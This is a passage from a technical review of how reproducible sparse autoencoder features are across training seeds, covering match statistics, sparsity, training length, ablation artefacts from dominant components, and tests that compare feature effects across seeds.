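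Two matches in two attempts are weak evidence. A feature with a reappearance probability of 0.22 would produce that result 5% of the time, so the 95% lower bound is only 0.22. In general, if all N SAEs contain a match, the bound is the value of p that solves pᴺ = 0.05:

| Comparison SAEs, all with a match | 95% lower bound on reappearance probability |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.22 |
| 4 | 0.47 |
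| 8 | 0.69 |
| 20 | 0.86 |
| 59 | 0.95 |
| 95 | 0.97 |

Showing that a feature reappears at least 95% of the time takes 59 matches in 59 comparisons, which requires 60 trained SAEs, including the anchor. With only two comparisons, a feature that reappears 60% of the time still has a 36% chance of matching in both.

A researcher who already knows how stable features usually are can infer more from two matches. In the main experiment of Gerasimov and colleagues, 52% of features reappeared almost always, 10% almost never, and the average probability was about 0.75. The remaining 38% must then average about 0.6. If they all had that probability, a feature found in both of two comparison SAEs would reappear in a third about 90% of the time. This estimate relies mostly on data from other features, and it applies only to SAEs trained in the same way.

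### Measured stability

The main published figures use different criteria, so they can't be ranked directly:

| Study | Model and dictionary size | Criterion | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B, 131,000 | Match in one other SAE, by encoder and decoder | 30% |
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia-160M, 32,768 | Match in one other SAE, by encoder and decoder | 42% |
| Song and colleagues | Pythia-160M, 16,384 | PW-MCC | 0.82 |
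| Song and colleagues | Gemma-2-2B, 65,536 | PW-MCC | 0.79 |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2, 16,384 | Average reappearance probability | 0.75 |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2, 16,384 | Match in at least 91 of 95 other SAEs | 52% |
| Lim and colleagues | Pythia-70M, 8,192 | Match in both of two other SAEs | 64% |

All of these are TopK SAEs. Song and colleagues round their results to 0.80 and use them to argue that high consistency is attainable. Their conclusions conflict with those of Paulo and Belrose more than their numbers do, because a dictionary can have a high average cosine similarity even when many of its features fail a strict test on both encoder and decoder.

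Paulo and Belrose also trained nine SAEs for Pythia-160M and counted the features that appeared in only one of them. If every feature had a 42% chance of a match in each new SAE, only about 1% would remain unmatched after eight comparisons, but about 35% did. Features evidently differ a great deal in how likely they are to recur, and some may reappear only after many more runs.

Gerasimov and colleagues found a similar split with 96 SAEs. They call a feature stable if its estimated probability of reappearing is at least 0.95, and unstable if it is at most 0.05. The proportions vary by model and layer, from 34% stable and 22% unstable at layer 4 of GPT-2 to 68% and 0.5% at layer 18 of Gemma-2 2B. Small differences between these percentages are weak evidence, because one of their tables gives 52% stable and another gives 45% for what appears to be the same GPT-2 setting.

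The effect of dictionary size is less clear. Paulo and Belrose found that larger dictionaries shared a smaller fraction of their features across seeds. Gerasimov and colleagues found that quadrupling the dictionary lowered the stable share from 68% to 51% at layer 18 of Gemma-2 2B, but raised it from 34% to 39% at layer 4 of GPT-2. At layer 7 of Pythia-160M, the unstable share rose from 6% to 47%. The stability of one released SAE therefore does not reliably predict the stability of a wider SAE on the same layer.

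### Sparsity

All three studies that tested several values of k in TopK SAEs found that stability eventually falls as k, the number of active features, increases. Lim and colleagues found the sharpest drop, in SAEs trained on one billion tokens of activations from Pythia-70M. The share of features with a match in both other SAEs was 64% at k = 64, 56% at k = 128 and 3.4% at k = 256.

Dead features explain only part of the collapse. At k = 256, 69% of features never fired, compared with 0.2% and 1.4% at the lower values of k, but only about 16% of the features that did fire were stable. The 0.7 threshold does not explain the collapse. When Lim and colleagues replaced it with a cut-off based on each dictionary's chance level, no more than 15% of features had a match at k = 256, compared with at least 66% at the lower values.

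A likely cause is the one suggested earlier for Bal's toy model, since many dictionaries can reconstruct the activations well with 256 active features in 512 dimensions. Raising k to lower reconstruction error can therefore make the stability check harder to pass.

Song and colleagues varied k on synthetic data in which exactly eight features were active at a time. Recovery of the true features was best at k = 8, dropped sharply at lower values and declined slowly at higher ones. For real data, they suggest training several SAEs at each value of k and choosing the value with the highest PW-MCC.

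### Training length

Reconstruction error stops improving long before features become consistent across seeds. Liu, in *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2026), trained SAEs on a small transformer that does arithmetic modulo 113. Reconstruction loss levelled off by epoch 20, when dictionaries from different seeds were still no more similar than random ones. For TopK SAEs, similarity kept rising for more than 1,000 epochs and approached an average best-match cosine of 0.73, 2.44 times the chance level.

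Liu found the same separation in Pythia models with 70 million to 410 million parameters. At one layer of the largest, dictionaries of very different sizes all reached between 4.3 and 4.7 times the chance level after enough training, although shorter runs had suggested that stability depended on dictionary size. (These multiples do not mean closer matches than in the arithmetic model. Chance is lower in a larger activation space, and 4.7 times chance at that layer is a cosine of at most about 0.63.)

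A researcher who stops training when the reconstruction loss flattens may reject features that would have become stable later. An early measurement can also overstate stability. In Liu's experiments, restarting dead features produced a similarity of 0.888 at epoch 10, but it later fell below that of SAEs trained without restarts. Measuring stability at several checkpoints would reveal both problems.

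More training does not make every feature stable. Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on 10 million to 10 billion tokens. The share of unstable features fell at first and then levelled off at about 8%, while the share of stable features was still rising slowly at 10 billion tokens.

### Why studies disagree about TopK and ReLU

Paulo and Belrose found that ReLU SAEs trained with an L1 penalty were more stable than TopK SAEs, even at the same sparsity. Song and colleagues instead found that TopK SAEs were more stable, with a PW-MCC of 0.82 for TopK and 0.47 for ReLU on Pythia-160M, and 0.79 and 0.57 on Gemma-2-2B.

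One reason is that Song and colleagues tried several sparsity settings for each design and kept the one with the highest PW-MCC, so the SAEs they compared did not have the same L0. For Pythia-160M, the best settings were the smallest k and the largest L1 penalty they tried, so even sparser SAEs might have scored higher.

The other reason is that dead features pull down an average over the whole dictionary. Training doesn't push a feature that never fires towards a direction that another SAE would also learn, so its match is probably close to chance. Song and colleagues report that their ReLU SAE had many more dead or nearly dead features than their TopK SAE. If the ReLU SAE's live features matched as well as the TopK SAE's features and its dead ones matched at a chance level of 0.15, about half its dictionary would have to be dead to bring the average down to 0.47. They don't report a count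 that would show whether dead features explain the whole gap.

Gerasimov and colleagues trained their SAEs with an extra loss term that revives dead features, and they report L0 and explained variance together. These are some of their results for GPT-2:

| SAE | L0 | Explained variance | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 | 62 | 0.833 | 81% | 0.3% |
| ReLU with L1 | 91 | 0.856 | 76% | 0.6% |
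| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 62% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 52% | 9.8% |
| TopK | 80 | 0.902 | 50% | 11.8% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 0.902 | 60% | 3.8% |

At an L0 of about 62, the ReLU SAE is far more stable than the TopK SAE but explains less variance. When the two explain similar amounts of variance, the ReLU SAE is still more stable, with 76% stable features at an explained variance of 0.856, compared with 62% for the TopK SAE at 0.862. In that comparison, the ReLU SAE uses almost three times as many active features. BatchTopK was almost identical to TopK in both stability and explained variance.

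Song and colleagues also have a theoretical argument for TopK. They use a theorem which says that two dictionaries must be the same, up to order and scaling, if three conditions hold:

- Both reconstruct the data perfectly with at most k active features per input.
- In each dictionary, no two different sets of k-sparse codes give the same activation.
- The data include a sufficiently rich collection of k-sparse combinations.

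TopK enforces the limit on active features directly, and they argue that training also pushes the SAE towards meeting the other requirements. But real SAEs leave some reconstruction error, and the theorem's collection contains k·C(n, k)² activations, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k features from n. For 16,384 features and k = 20, that is about 10¹³³ activations. The theorem shows that consistency is possible in principle, but it can't explain the stability of an SAE trained on 500 million tokens.

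Their synthetic test strongly favours TopK. With 16 true features in eight dimensions, TopK recovered them with an average cosine of 0.97, compared with 0.63 for ReLU. Random directions would score roughly 0.6 in so few dimensions, so the ReLU SAE had learned almost nothing about the true features. This fits Korznikov and colleagues' earlier results on synthetic data. On language models, however, the evidence from matched comparisons favours ReLU, though stability across seeds does not show that the ReLU features are the right ones.

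A researcher who wants both stability and low error can combine several runs. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the features of independently trained SAEs, removed near-duplicates, and initialized a new SAE with the features that recurred most often. After brief training on about two million tokens, the new SAE explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary TopK SAE and had fewer unstable features. On *SAEBench*, it scored slightly better on probing and interpretability but slightly worse on two tests of concept removal.

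### Predicting stability from one run

Training dozens of SAEs takes a lot of compute, so Lim and colleagues tried to use a single run to predict which features would recur. They gave a simple classifier six statistics for each feature: how often it fires, its average code when it does, how much reconstruction error rises without it, the length of its encoder row, its encoder bias, and *neighbour crowding*. Neighbour crowding is the average cosine between the feature's decoder direction and those of its ten nearest neighbours in the same SAE.

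For TopK SAEs with k = 64, the classifier reached an AUROC of 0.869. AUROC is the chance that the classifier ranks a randomly chosen stable feature above a randomly chosen unstable one, so guessing would score 0.5. Crowding alone reached 0.816, and firing frequency alone reached 0.610.

The weak result for frequency seems to conflict with the strong trend that Song and colleagues found, but this may be because the two studies included different features. Lim and colleagues left out features that fired fewer than 100 times in 1.31 million tokens, or about 76 times per million. This cutoff removes most of the rare features that had the worst matches in Song and colleagues' study.

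Crowded features recurred more often than isolated ones, which surprised Lim and colleagues. They had expected the opposite, because each run can arrange its directions in more ways in a crowded region. One explanation is that every run places many features in the same important regions. Another is that a feature in a crowded region can easily match some neighbour above 0.7, even if its true counterpart is missing. Lim and colleagues consider the second explanation less likely because matched features usually fired on the same tokens.

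The classifier also works on other models. After training on Pythia-70M, it scored 0.846 on Pythia-160M and 0.819 on Pythia-410M, close to the scores of classifiers trained on those models' own labels. On GPT-2, it scored 0.772 when the statistics were rescaled using GPT-2's own averages and spreads, but 0.414 without rescaling, which is worse than guessing. The classifier transferred poorly across training lengths. A version fitted after 50 million tokens scored 0.697 at one billion.

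Gerasimov and colleagues found that a feature's text description helps predict whether the feature is stable across training seeds. They gave GPT-5 labeled descriptions of 50 stable and 50 unstable features, without telling it what the labels meant, and it classified 100 new descriptions with 88% accuracy.

Both tests are easier than the decision a researcher faces, because they leave out features with intermediate stability. Lim and colleagues excluded features that matched in only one of the two other SAEs, and their classifier still ranked about one in eight stable–unstable pairs in the wrong order. The classifier could help a researcher choose which features to study, but any feature in a causal claim still needs to be checked against newly trained SAEs.

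## What an unstable feature can still show

A feature can fail the stability check for two reasons. Its direction may come from the random seed and correspond to nothing in the model. Or the model may use the region of activation space around that direction, but SAEs trained with different seeds may divide the region into different features. In that case, the single feature is a poor unit for a causal claim, but a group of features, or the space they span, may be a good one.

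### Different axes for the same plane

Suppose that part of an activation varies over a plane, with no direction in the plane more common than any other. Because codes are never negative, an SAE needs at least three directions to reach every point. One seed might learn three directions that are 120 degrees apart:

a₁ = (1, 0), a₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), a₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

Another seed might learn the same arrangement turned by 60 degrees:

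b₁ = (0.5, 0.87), b₂ = (−1, 0), b₃ = (0.5, −0.87)

Every a has a cosine of 0.5 or −1 with every b, so all six features fail a threshold of 0.7. With absolute cosines they would all pass, because each direction has its exact opposite in the other set. Yet both sets span the same plane and describe it equally well. The activation (1.5, 0.87) is 2a₁ + a₂ in the first SAE and 2b₁ + b₃ in the second. Both descriptions have the same error, number of active features and total code, so the training loss is the same for both, which is called basis ambiguity.

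The same ambiguity affects ablation results. Removing a₁'s contribution leaves (−0.5, 0.87), while removing b₁'s leaves the opposite point, (0.5, −0.87). Removing all three features' contributions leaves zero in both SAEs.

The example depends on an unlucky rotation, since about three quarters of the possible rotations would leave every feature with a match above 0.7. In a subspace with many dimensions, two sets of directions rarely match by chance, so basis ambiguity could make most features fail.

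### Reproducible subspaces

Gerasimov and colleagues looked for this pattern in their 96 SAEs for GPT-2. They first measured how many dimensions the unstable features occupy, using the effective rank of their decoder directions:

effective rank = exp(−Σ pₖ ln pₖ), with pₖ = σₖ / Σ σⱼ

Here the σₖ are the singular values of the matrix of directions, which measure how far the directions extend along each of a set of perpendicular axes. Directions spread equally across r dimensions would have an effective rank of r. In GPT-2's 768 dimensions, the unstable features had an effective rank of about 450 to 500, compared with about 620 for sets of stable features of the same size.

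They then took the main axes of one SAE's unstable features and found that these captured nearly as much of another SAE's unstable directions as that SAE's own axes did. A simple classifier trained to recognise one SAE's unstable features from their decoder directions also worked about as well on another SAE, with an F1 score of around 0.7. Unstable features therefore tend to occupy the same region in every run, even though the individual directions differ.

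However, the region is large. Two unrelated 450-dimensional subspaces of a 768-dimensional space would overlap by 59%, so a high overlap alone proves little. A causal claim about "the unstable subspace" of GPT-2 would also cover more than half of the activation space's dimensions.

Gerasimov and colleagues built synthetic activations to show that basis ambiguity could cause such instability. The activations had 32 dimensions and were made from 100 known features, 80 with unrestricted directions and 20 that lay in a single plane. The SAEs recovered the 80 almost perfectly under every seed. Features in the plane reappeared only about 25% of the time, but the subspaces learned for them agreed across seeds more than expected by chance.

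This probably involves more than a rotation within the plane. If an SAE had spread even ten directions over the plane at random, at least one would fall within 46 degrees of a given direction about 95% of the time. A rate of 25% suggests that the SAEs used few directions there, or that many of those directions pointed partly out of the plane and mixed with other features. Gerasimov and colleagues say that the experiment demonstrates one possible mechanism but does not prove that this mechanism produces every unstable feature in a real model.

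### What unstable features contribute on average

Unstable features in these SAEs also had less effect on the model. Gerasimov and colleagues set the codes of N randomly chosen stable features to zero, then did the same with 4N unstable ones, using more because unstable features fire less often (on 0.18% of tokens, compared with 0.44% for stable features). Masking the unstable features barely lowered explained variance and only modestly increased prediction loss, while masking the stable ones did much more harm. In another test, they started new SAEs from the features that recurred least. After brief training, these SAEs reconstructed activations less accurately than one that had started from random directions and trained for just as long.

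The word "substring" also appeared more often in descriptions of unstable features (39%) than of stable ones (11%), while "phrase" appeared more often for stable features (32%) than for unstable ones (4%). Typical unstable features fired on words beginning with "Tor" or "El", and typical stable ones on reflexive pronouns or the phrase "so as to". There are many reasonable ways to group words by their opening letters, which may be why the groups differed between runs.

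Like splice cost, these results are averages over ordinary text, so they are weak evidence of what a rare feature does on the prompts where it fires.

### The features with the largest effects

Delisle and Tan found that the most important features in models with massive activations were less stable than randomly chosen ones, which is surprising if stable features matter more on average. They spliced an SAE's reconstruction into the model, set one feature's code to zero at a time, and ranked the features by how much the prediction loss rose. In GPT-2, Qwen-2.5-7B and three Pythia models, an average of 43.5 to 48 of the top 50 features had no match above 0.7 in another seed, compared with 19 to 27 of 50 features chosen at random.

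The pattern depends on how much of the variance lies along the first principal component. In the two Gemma models, where this share is lowest, 87% and 92% of the top 50 features had a match. In Pythia-1.4B, the top features were unstable in a middle layer, where the first component held over 90% of the variance. In the final layer, where it held 11%, 96% of the top features had a match.

The unstable top features mostly belong to a small group that Delisle and Tan call tiles. Each tile points partly along the dominant component, and together the tiles rebuild it. A model's SAE had 38 to 106 tiles, about 1% of its live features, and at most 2.6% of the tiles recurred. By contrast, a few SAEs contained a feature that pointed almost entirely along the component, and this feature reappeared in every run.

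### Why removing a tile does so much damage

Let v be the dominant direction and u any direction perpendicular to it. Two tiles can have the decoder directions

d₊ = 0.2v + 0.98u and d₋ = 0.2v − 0.98u

Each tile in the pair needs a code of 250 to reconstruct an activation of 100v. The tiles contribute 50v + 245u and 50v − 245u, so the u terms cancel and the sum is exactly 100v. Training with a second seed can produce a pair that does the same with u′, a direction perpendicular to both v and u, in place of u. The new tiles would have a cosine of 0.04 with the first pair, because they share only their small components along v.

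Ablating d₊ removes 50v from the activation, but it also adds −245u, because the two tiles no longer cancel along u. Most of the edit is a vector that was never in the activation, and its direction, u, came from the seed. The rise in loss is real, but it mainly measures how the model responds to that vector.

Delisle and Tan tested this by removing only the part of each top-50 feature's contribution that was perpendicular to the dominant component. In four of the affected models, this reproduced 88% to 100% of the loss increase from removing the whole contribution. Their results for Qwen also show what changes when the 50 features are removed together:

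| Rise in prediction loss, Qwen's top 50 | Whole contribution | Part along v | Perpendicular part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removed one at a time, effects added | 5.50 | 0.28 | 5.07 |
| Removed together | 5.65 | 4.43 | 1.98 |

Ablating a single feature does damage almost entirely through the part of it that is orthogonal to the dominant component. When the features are ablated together, these orthogonal parts largely cancel, and most of the damage comes from losing the dominant component. The group ablation is therefore evidence that Qwen uses this component, while the single ablations mostly reflect how one SAE happened to divide it.

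Unlike in the plane example, the tiles of two seeds do not span the same space. For 141 Qwen features that leaned towards the component, the average squared cosine between the spans of two SAEs was 0.36, compared with 0.04 for random subspaces and 1 for identical spans. The sum of the tiles' contributions does recur across seeds, so a claim about tiles should refer to that sum.

### Making important features recur

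A penalty on the total size of the codes discourages tiling. In the example, the two tiles need codes adding up to 500, while a single feature along v would need only 100. Training a TopK SAE does not favor the single feature, because TopK limits only how many features fire.

Delisle and Tan added such a penalty, with a strength of 0.3, to TopK SAEs for GPT-2. The share of the top 50 features that recurred rose from 6.4% to 94.9%. The average number of active features per token barely changed, from 64.00 to 63.47, and the unexplained share of the variance outside the dominant component fell from 0.1394 to 0.1387.

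However, the number of features pointing partly along the component grew from 65 to about 1,300 per SAE, so the penalty did not simply replace the tiles with one aligned feature. The share of these features that recurred rose from 3% to 72%. The penalty seems to have made their other parts reproducible as well, since the average cosine outside the dominant component rose from 0.17 to 0.83 for matched top features.

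The right penalty strength depends on the training set-up. In a separate GPT-2 experiment that also limited the size of the gradients, the same penalty of 0.3 left an average of 0.05 active features per token and destroyed the reconstruction. In Pythia-1.4B, a penalty of 10 left 54% of the variance outside the component unexplained, but 98% of the top features recurred across seeds. A stability check alone would have accepted nearly all of them, so stability and reconstruction error need to be read together.

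Training the SAE without the dominant component, the bypass described earlier, raised the share of recurring top features from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5% in the affected models. Two other remedies don't require retraining the SAE. The first is to drop every feature whose squared cosine with the dominant component is at least 0.01 before ranking the rest. This excluded less than 4% of live features in each model, and 77.5–96% of the new top 50 recurred. The second is to ignore the first token of each text when measuring the effects, which raised the share of recurring top features in GPT-2 from 5.5% to 70%. This is unlikely to be enough for Qwen, where the component still dominates after the first tokens are excluded.

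The choice of ablation also affects recurrence. When Delisle and Tan replaced each active code with another positive value of the same feature instead of with zero, 83% of GPT-2's top 50 recurred without any retraining, compared with only 27.5% in Pythia-1.4B. Recurrence probably improved in GPT-2 because a tile's code varies little across massive activations, so a typical replacement hardly disturbs the cancellation.

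A corrected ranking also gave better features for controlling a specific behaviour. Delisle and Tan chose five features from the top 50 of each ranking and tried to switch a model's preference between "is" and "are" by copying the features' codes from a sentence with a different subject. An edit counted as a success if copying from that sentence switched the verb but copying from a sentence with a different non-subject noun did not.

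| Model | Original top 50 | Aligned features excluded | Bypass |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0% | 9.0% | 7.1% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0% | 31.9% | 37.5% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0% | 4.2% | 2.0% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 64.8% | 64.8% | 64.1% |

In the first three models, the original top features and random active features both scored 0%. Success stayed low for GPT-2 and Qwen after the correction, and Pythia-160M scored 0% with every set of features. Recurring features were therefore not always enough to control the verb.

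### How the two findings fit together

The main difference is that Gerasimov and colleagues compared random samples of stable and unstable features, while Delisle and Tan looked at the top of a ranking. When more of the ranking is included, Delisle and Tan's results agree with those of Gerasimov and colleagues. In their GPT-2 SAEs, 5.5% of the top 50 features recurred, but 46% of the top 150 and 60% of the top 300 did, compared with 47% of the whole dictionary. Across all features, importance and stability were weakly positively correlated in every model.

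This may not be the full explanation. Tiles almost never recur, so if the SAEs of Gerasimov and colleagues had contained many of them, a large random sample of unstable features should have included some, and ablating it should have caused more damage. Their SAEs may have had fewer tiles because the researchers standardise the activations before training, which can reduce the weight of a dominant direction. They also trained on a billion tokens, whereas Delisle and Tan reused five million tokens about 16 times. Ranking the features of the longer-trained SAEs by ablation effect would show whether those SAEs have the same problem.

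A researcher who picks features for their large ablation effects is choosing from the part of the dictionary where this problem is most likely. If such a feature fails the stability check, that is a reason to measure its alignment with the dominant component before interpreting its effect.

### A claim of stable effects without stable features

*PhysSAE* makes the stronger claim that unstable features can have stable causal effects. It trains three small networks for each of six differential equations, and three SAEs on each network. Only 1.5% of features had a match above 0.7 in another SAE, but the paper reports that the effects of ablating features remained similarly concentrated in space and time. It measures concentration as the smallest share of the equation's domain that contains 80% of an ablation's effect.

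The experiment varied the wrong seed for this conclusion. Features were compared across SAEs trained on the same network, but the paper assesses the stability of their effects across different networks, and its procedure ablates features from only the first SAE of each. It gives a standard deviation below 0.05 for four of the six equations, while its results table shows spreads of 0.11 to 0.33. (Some of that may be variation between concepts.)

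The measure itself also says little about which feature a researcher has found. The ablated layer feeds directly into a linear output, so removing feature k changes the output by

Δu = fₖ · (W dₖ)

where W holds the output weights. W dₖ is the same at every point of the domain, so the effect has exactly the same shape as the feature's firing pattern. Any SAE whose features are mostly silent will have concentrated effects, whatever those features represent. *PhysSAE* also compares the features that best track a physical quantity with others of similar average activity. By its own definition, a negative difference means that the chosen feature is more concentrated, but the difference was positive for four of the six equations.

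To test the claim, a researcher would need to choose the best feature for the same quantity, such as a shock wave, in each of the three SAEs for one network. They could then ablate each feature and compare the effects point by point. If the effects agreed even though the decoder directions differed, this would support a claim about the network that doesn't depend on any one SAE.

### Does greater stability improve steering?

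*Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* offers some evidence that it might. The paper adds a penalty on the squared size of the SAE's weights. Because the decoder directions have a fixed length, the penalty in practice acts only on the encoder. In TopK SAEs for Pythia-70M, the share of live features whose encoder and decoder weights both closely matched those of the same partner feature rose from under 2% to about 35%.

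The paper then tested steering with individual features, using GPT-5.1 to judge whether the generated text had moved towards each feature's description. The success rate was 6.3% without the penalty and 13.0% with it. However, the test included only features with a valid description, which were all 300 sampled features without the penalty but only 185 of 300 with it. If the other 115 counted as failures, the rate with the penalty would be 8.0%, and the remaining difference could easily be due to chance.

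The penalty also left only about 1,700 of 16,384 features alive, and the weight-regularisation paper did not compare the result with an ordinary SAE of that size. As a rough comparison, 47% of features in Delisle and Tan's ordinary 2,048-feature SAEs for a middle layer of Pythia-70M had a decoder match above 0.7. That is close to the about 50% reported with the weight penalty, and far above the figure for the large dictionary without it, which was under 10%. Much of the gain in stability may therefore come from the smaller dictionary, as the paper also suggests.

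The experiment compared two SAEs that differed in size as well as stability, so even a reliable improvement in steering would not show that stable features steer better than unstable ones. A better test would compare steering with stable and unstable features from the same SAE, matched for how often and how strongly they fire.

### Moving a claim from a feature to a group

Whether instability disqualifies a feature depends on the claim. A claim about an edit can still hold, because it concerns a particular vector, which another laboratory can reuse without retraining anything. But such a claim may reveal little about the model. In the tiles example, most of a tile's effect comes from a vector that the edit itself introduced.

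A coverage claim already concerns a set of features, so a researcher can easily test it at the group level. The researcher repeats the selection in a second SAE and checks whether the new set accounts for as much of the behaviour as the first, even if no individual features match.

A researcher can transfer a claim about a concept from a single feature to a group only if the concept describes the whole group. Ablating a group of unstable features that respond to word beginnings might show that the model uses spelling, but it would not show that the model has a separate concept of words beginning with "Tor". Likewise, a claim about a single unit's role in a mechanism fails in the plane example, because nothing about the model distinguishes a₁ from b₁. The researcher could still claim that the model computes its answer through the plane.

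There are two ways to remove a group G:

group ablation: x′ = x − Σ fᵢ(x) dᵢ, summed over the features in G

subspace ablation: x′ = x − P(x − x̄)

P projects onto the space spanned by the group's decoder directions, and x̄ is the average activation. Group ablation removes only the group's contribution. Subspace ablation also removes what other features and the residual contribute in the same space, so it doesn't depend on how the SAE assigned codes.

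Group ablation suits tiles because their sum recurs across seeds, even though their span does not. It also suits small sets of features that together represent one quantity. For example, because codes can't be negative, one feature may represent a quantity's positive values and another its negative values. *PhysSAE* found that such pairs explained an average of 51% of the variance in a physical quantity, compared with 42% for one feature alone, and proposes ablating them together. Subspace ablation is better when the span recurs but the features within it do not.

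Steering a subspace needs more than the subspace itself, since a plane contains many directions. One option is to copy its content from another prompt:

x′ = x + P(y − x)

where y is the activation at the corresponding token of a prompt that produces the behaviour. This resembles the subject–verb edits, which copied individual codes instead of a projection.

The larger a group of features is, the weaker the claim it supports. Removing 450 of GPT-2's 768 dimensions would change almost any behaviour, so the effect has to exceed that of removing random subspaces with the same number of dimensions and a similar share of the variance. The group itself must also recur across seeds. To check this, a researcher can form the group by the same rule in each SAE, for example by clustering decoder directions, and then compare the effects on the same prompts. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder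 Seeds* compares the output effects of a feature and its match in this way, and the method would work equally well for two groups.

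## Features with matching directions but different effects

Decoder cosine compares the directions two features add to an activation, but not when the features fire, which depends on their encoders. Suppose two SAEs have learned the same "refusal" direction, but one SAE's feature fires on requests for malware and the other's fires on requests for medical advice. Their decoder cosine is 1, so they pass any stability threshold. But ablating each feature changes the model's replies to the requests that feature fires on, so the two ablations have different effects.

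Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, compared encoder rows and decoder directions separately with the model's token vectors to see which input tokens switch a feature on and which output tokens it promotes. In the early layers of Llama-3.1-8B, many encoder rows responded to a coherent group of input tokens, but almost no decoder directions promoted a coherent group of output tokens. In the final layer, over half the decoder directions did, but almost no encoder rows responded to a coherent group of input tokens. In Gemma 2, where each feature's encoder and decoder vectors are closely aligned, the two comparisons gave similar results.

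Comparing encoder rows as well, as Paulo and Belrose do, makes a false match less likely but doesn't guarantee that two features fire together. A feature's activation also depends on its bias or threshold and, in a TopK SAE, on how strongly the other features respond to the same input. The direct test is to ablate each feature and compare the effects.

### Ablating a feature and its match

In *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, Karl Li ran this test on DINOv2 and SigLIP, two vision encoders that turn an image into one vector per patch. Li used three settings, each with five ReLU SAEs whose seeds changed both the initialisation and the order of the training data. He sampled 128 features from each SAE and used one-to-one decoder matching to pair them with features in the other four, giving 2,560 pairs per setting.

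Let δ be the change in the encoder's output when Li ablates a feature of SAE A, and δ′ the change when he ablates its match in SAE B. The output error is

ε = Σ‖δ′ − δ‖² / Σ‖δ‖²

summed over every output vector of 500 images that Li had kept out of SAE training. A pair passes if ε is at most 0.25, which means that the difference between the two effects is at most half as large as the original effect. A match that has the right effect at half strength scores exactly 0.25. A match that has no effect scores 1. Both ablations subtract a feature's contribution from the true activation, so the residual stays in place.

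| | DINOv2, layer 6 | SigLIP, layer 11 | DINOv2, layer 11, half width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features per SAE | 6,144 | 6,144 | 3,072 |
| Active features per token | 552 | 223 | 76 |
| FVU | 0.105 | 0.096 | 0.045 |
| Pairs that pass, of 2,560 | 304 (12%) | 1,057 (41%) | 1,790 (70%) |
| Pairs with encoder and decoder cosines above 0.7 | 512 | 1,338 | 2,016 |
| Share of those pairs that pass | 59% | 79% | 89% |
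| Features that pass with all four matches, of 640 | 50 (8%) | 211 (33%) | 368 (58%) |

Changing the limit from 0.25 changes the pass rates but not their order. The rates are 7.5%, 34% and 61% with a limit of 0.1, and 16%, 46% and 75% with a limit of 0.5.

Each setting differs in one way from a development setting, DINOv2 at layer 11 with 6,144 features, where 40.5% of pairs passed. Switching to SigLIP hardly changed the pass rate, moving to layer 6 lowered it to 12%, and halving the number of features raised it to 70%. The number of active features also differed between settings, and the SAEs with the most active features had the lowest pass rate. This fits the earlier evidence that many different dictionaries can reconstruct the activations when hundreds of features fire at once. But the experiment can't separate the effect of the number of active features from the effects of layer and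 width.

In all three settings, every pair that passed had encoder and decoder cosines above 0.7, so a check that requires both would have rejected none of them. But it would also have accepted many pairs that failed, including 208 of the 512 at layer 6. This means that 41% of the apparently recurring features at that layer had matches with a different effect.

Whether a pair passes seems to depend mostly on the feature, and much less on which other SAE supplies the match. At layer 6, 50 of the 640 sampled features pass with all four matches. If every pair had an independent 12% chance of passing, only about one feature in 5,000 would do so, and the sample would probably contain none. Features that pass with all four matches supply 66% of the passing pairs at layer 6 and about 80% in the other two settings.

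### Controls

Li used several controls to check that unrelated features rarely pass:

- *Random decoders.* None of the 3,200 pairs passed in any setting when the second SAE had random, fixed decoder directions.
- *SAEs trained on noise.* Li trained SAEs on random vectors with the same covariance as the real activations, in two of the settings. One pair out of 5,120 passed.
- *Permuted matches.* None of the 1,536 pairs passed in any setting when each feature received another feature's match from the same trained SAE.
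- *Shuffled encoders.* Li copied each SAE and moved the encoder rows and biases from one feature to another, leaving the decoder alone. Every feature then had a decoder cosine of exactly 1 with its counterpart in the copy, but none of the 640 pairs passed in any setting.

The shuffled encoders are an artificial case, but they show that no decoder cosine, however high, is enough to establish that two features have the same effect.

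A feature might also fail because SAE B has divided its contribution among several features. Li tested this by building replacements from up to eight features of SAE B, and then from a weighted sum of all its features. The weighted sums raised the total number of passing pairs only slightly, to 345, 1,104 and 1,852. Among pairs with a cosine of 0.7 or lower, they made 2 of 2,048 pass at layer 6, 4 of 1,222 in SigLIP and 11 of 544 in the half-width setting. For most of these features, no fixed combination of SAE B's features has the same effect. This test doesn't rule out that a group of features from SAE A has a counterpart in SAE B.

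Li also checked whether features that pass keep the same meaning. He named a feature after an object category if that category covered at least half of its activity, but more than nine in ten features got no name. In the half-width setting, among pairs where both features had names, the names matched in all 165 passing pairs and in 17 of 18 failing pairs. These few named features suggest that two features can share a name and still have clearly different effects.

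### The layer error

The output test requires running the later layers for every ablation. A test that needs less compute compares what the two features contribute at the layer where they are ablated.

On one token, a feature with code z and unit direction d contributes zd, and its match contributes z′d′. The squared distance between them is

‖z′d′ − zd‖² = z² + z′² − 2zz′(d·d′)

Summing over all tokens and dividing by Σz², the total squared size of the original contributions, gives

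layer error = 1 + r² − 2rcρ

- c is the decoder cosine, d·d′.
- ρ is the code cosine, Σzz′ / √(Σz² Σz′²), which is high when the features fire on the same tokens with proportional strength.
- r is the ratio of code norms, √(Σz′² / Σz²), which compares how strongly they fire overall.

Two matches can have the same decoder cosine, c = 0.95, and the same overall strength, r = 1, but different layer errors. If the codes in the first match agree closely, with ρ = 0.95, its layer error is 2 − 2 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.195, below the limit of 0.25. If ρ is 0.6 in the second, its error is 2 − 2 × 0.95 × 0.6 = 0.86. Ablating the second match would do little to reproduce the original edit, but a stability check that compares only decoders would give both matches the same score.

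The formula also shows that a decoder cosine of 0.7 is too low for this purpose. For given values of c and ρ, the error is smallest where its derivative with respect to r is zero:

2r − 2cρ = 0, so r = cρ

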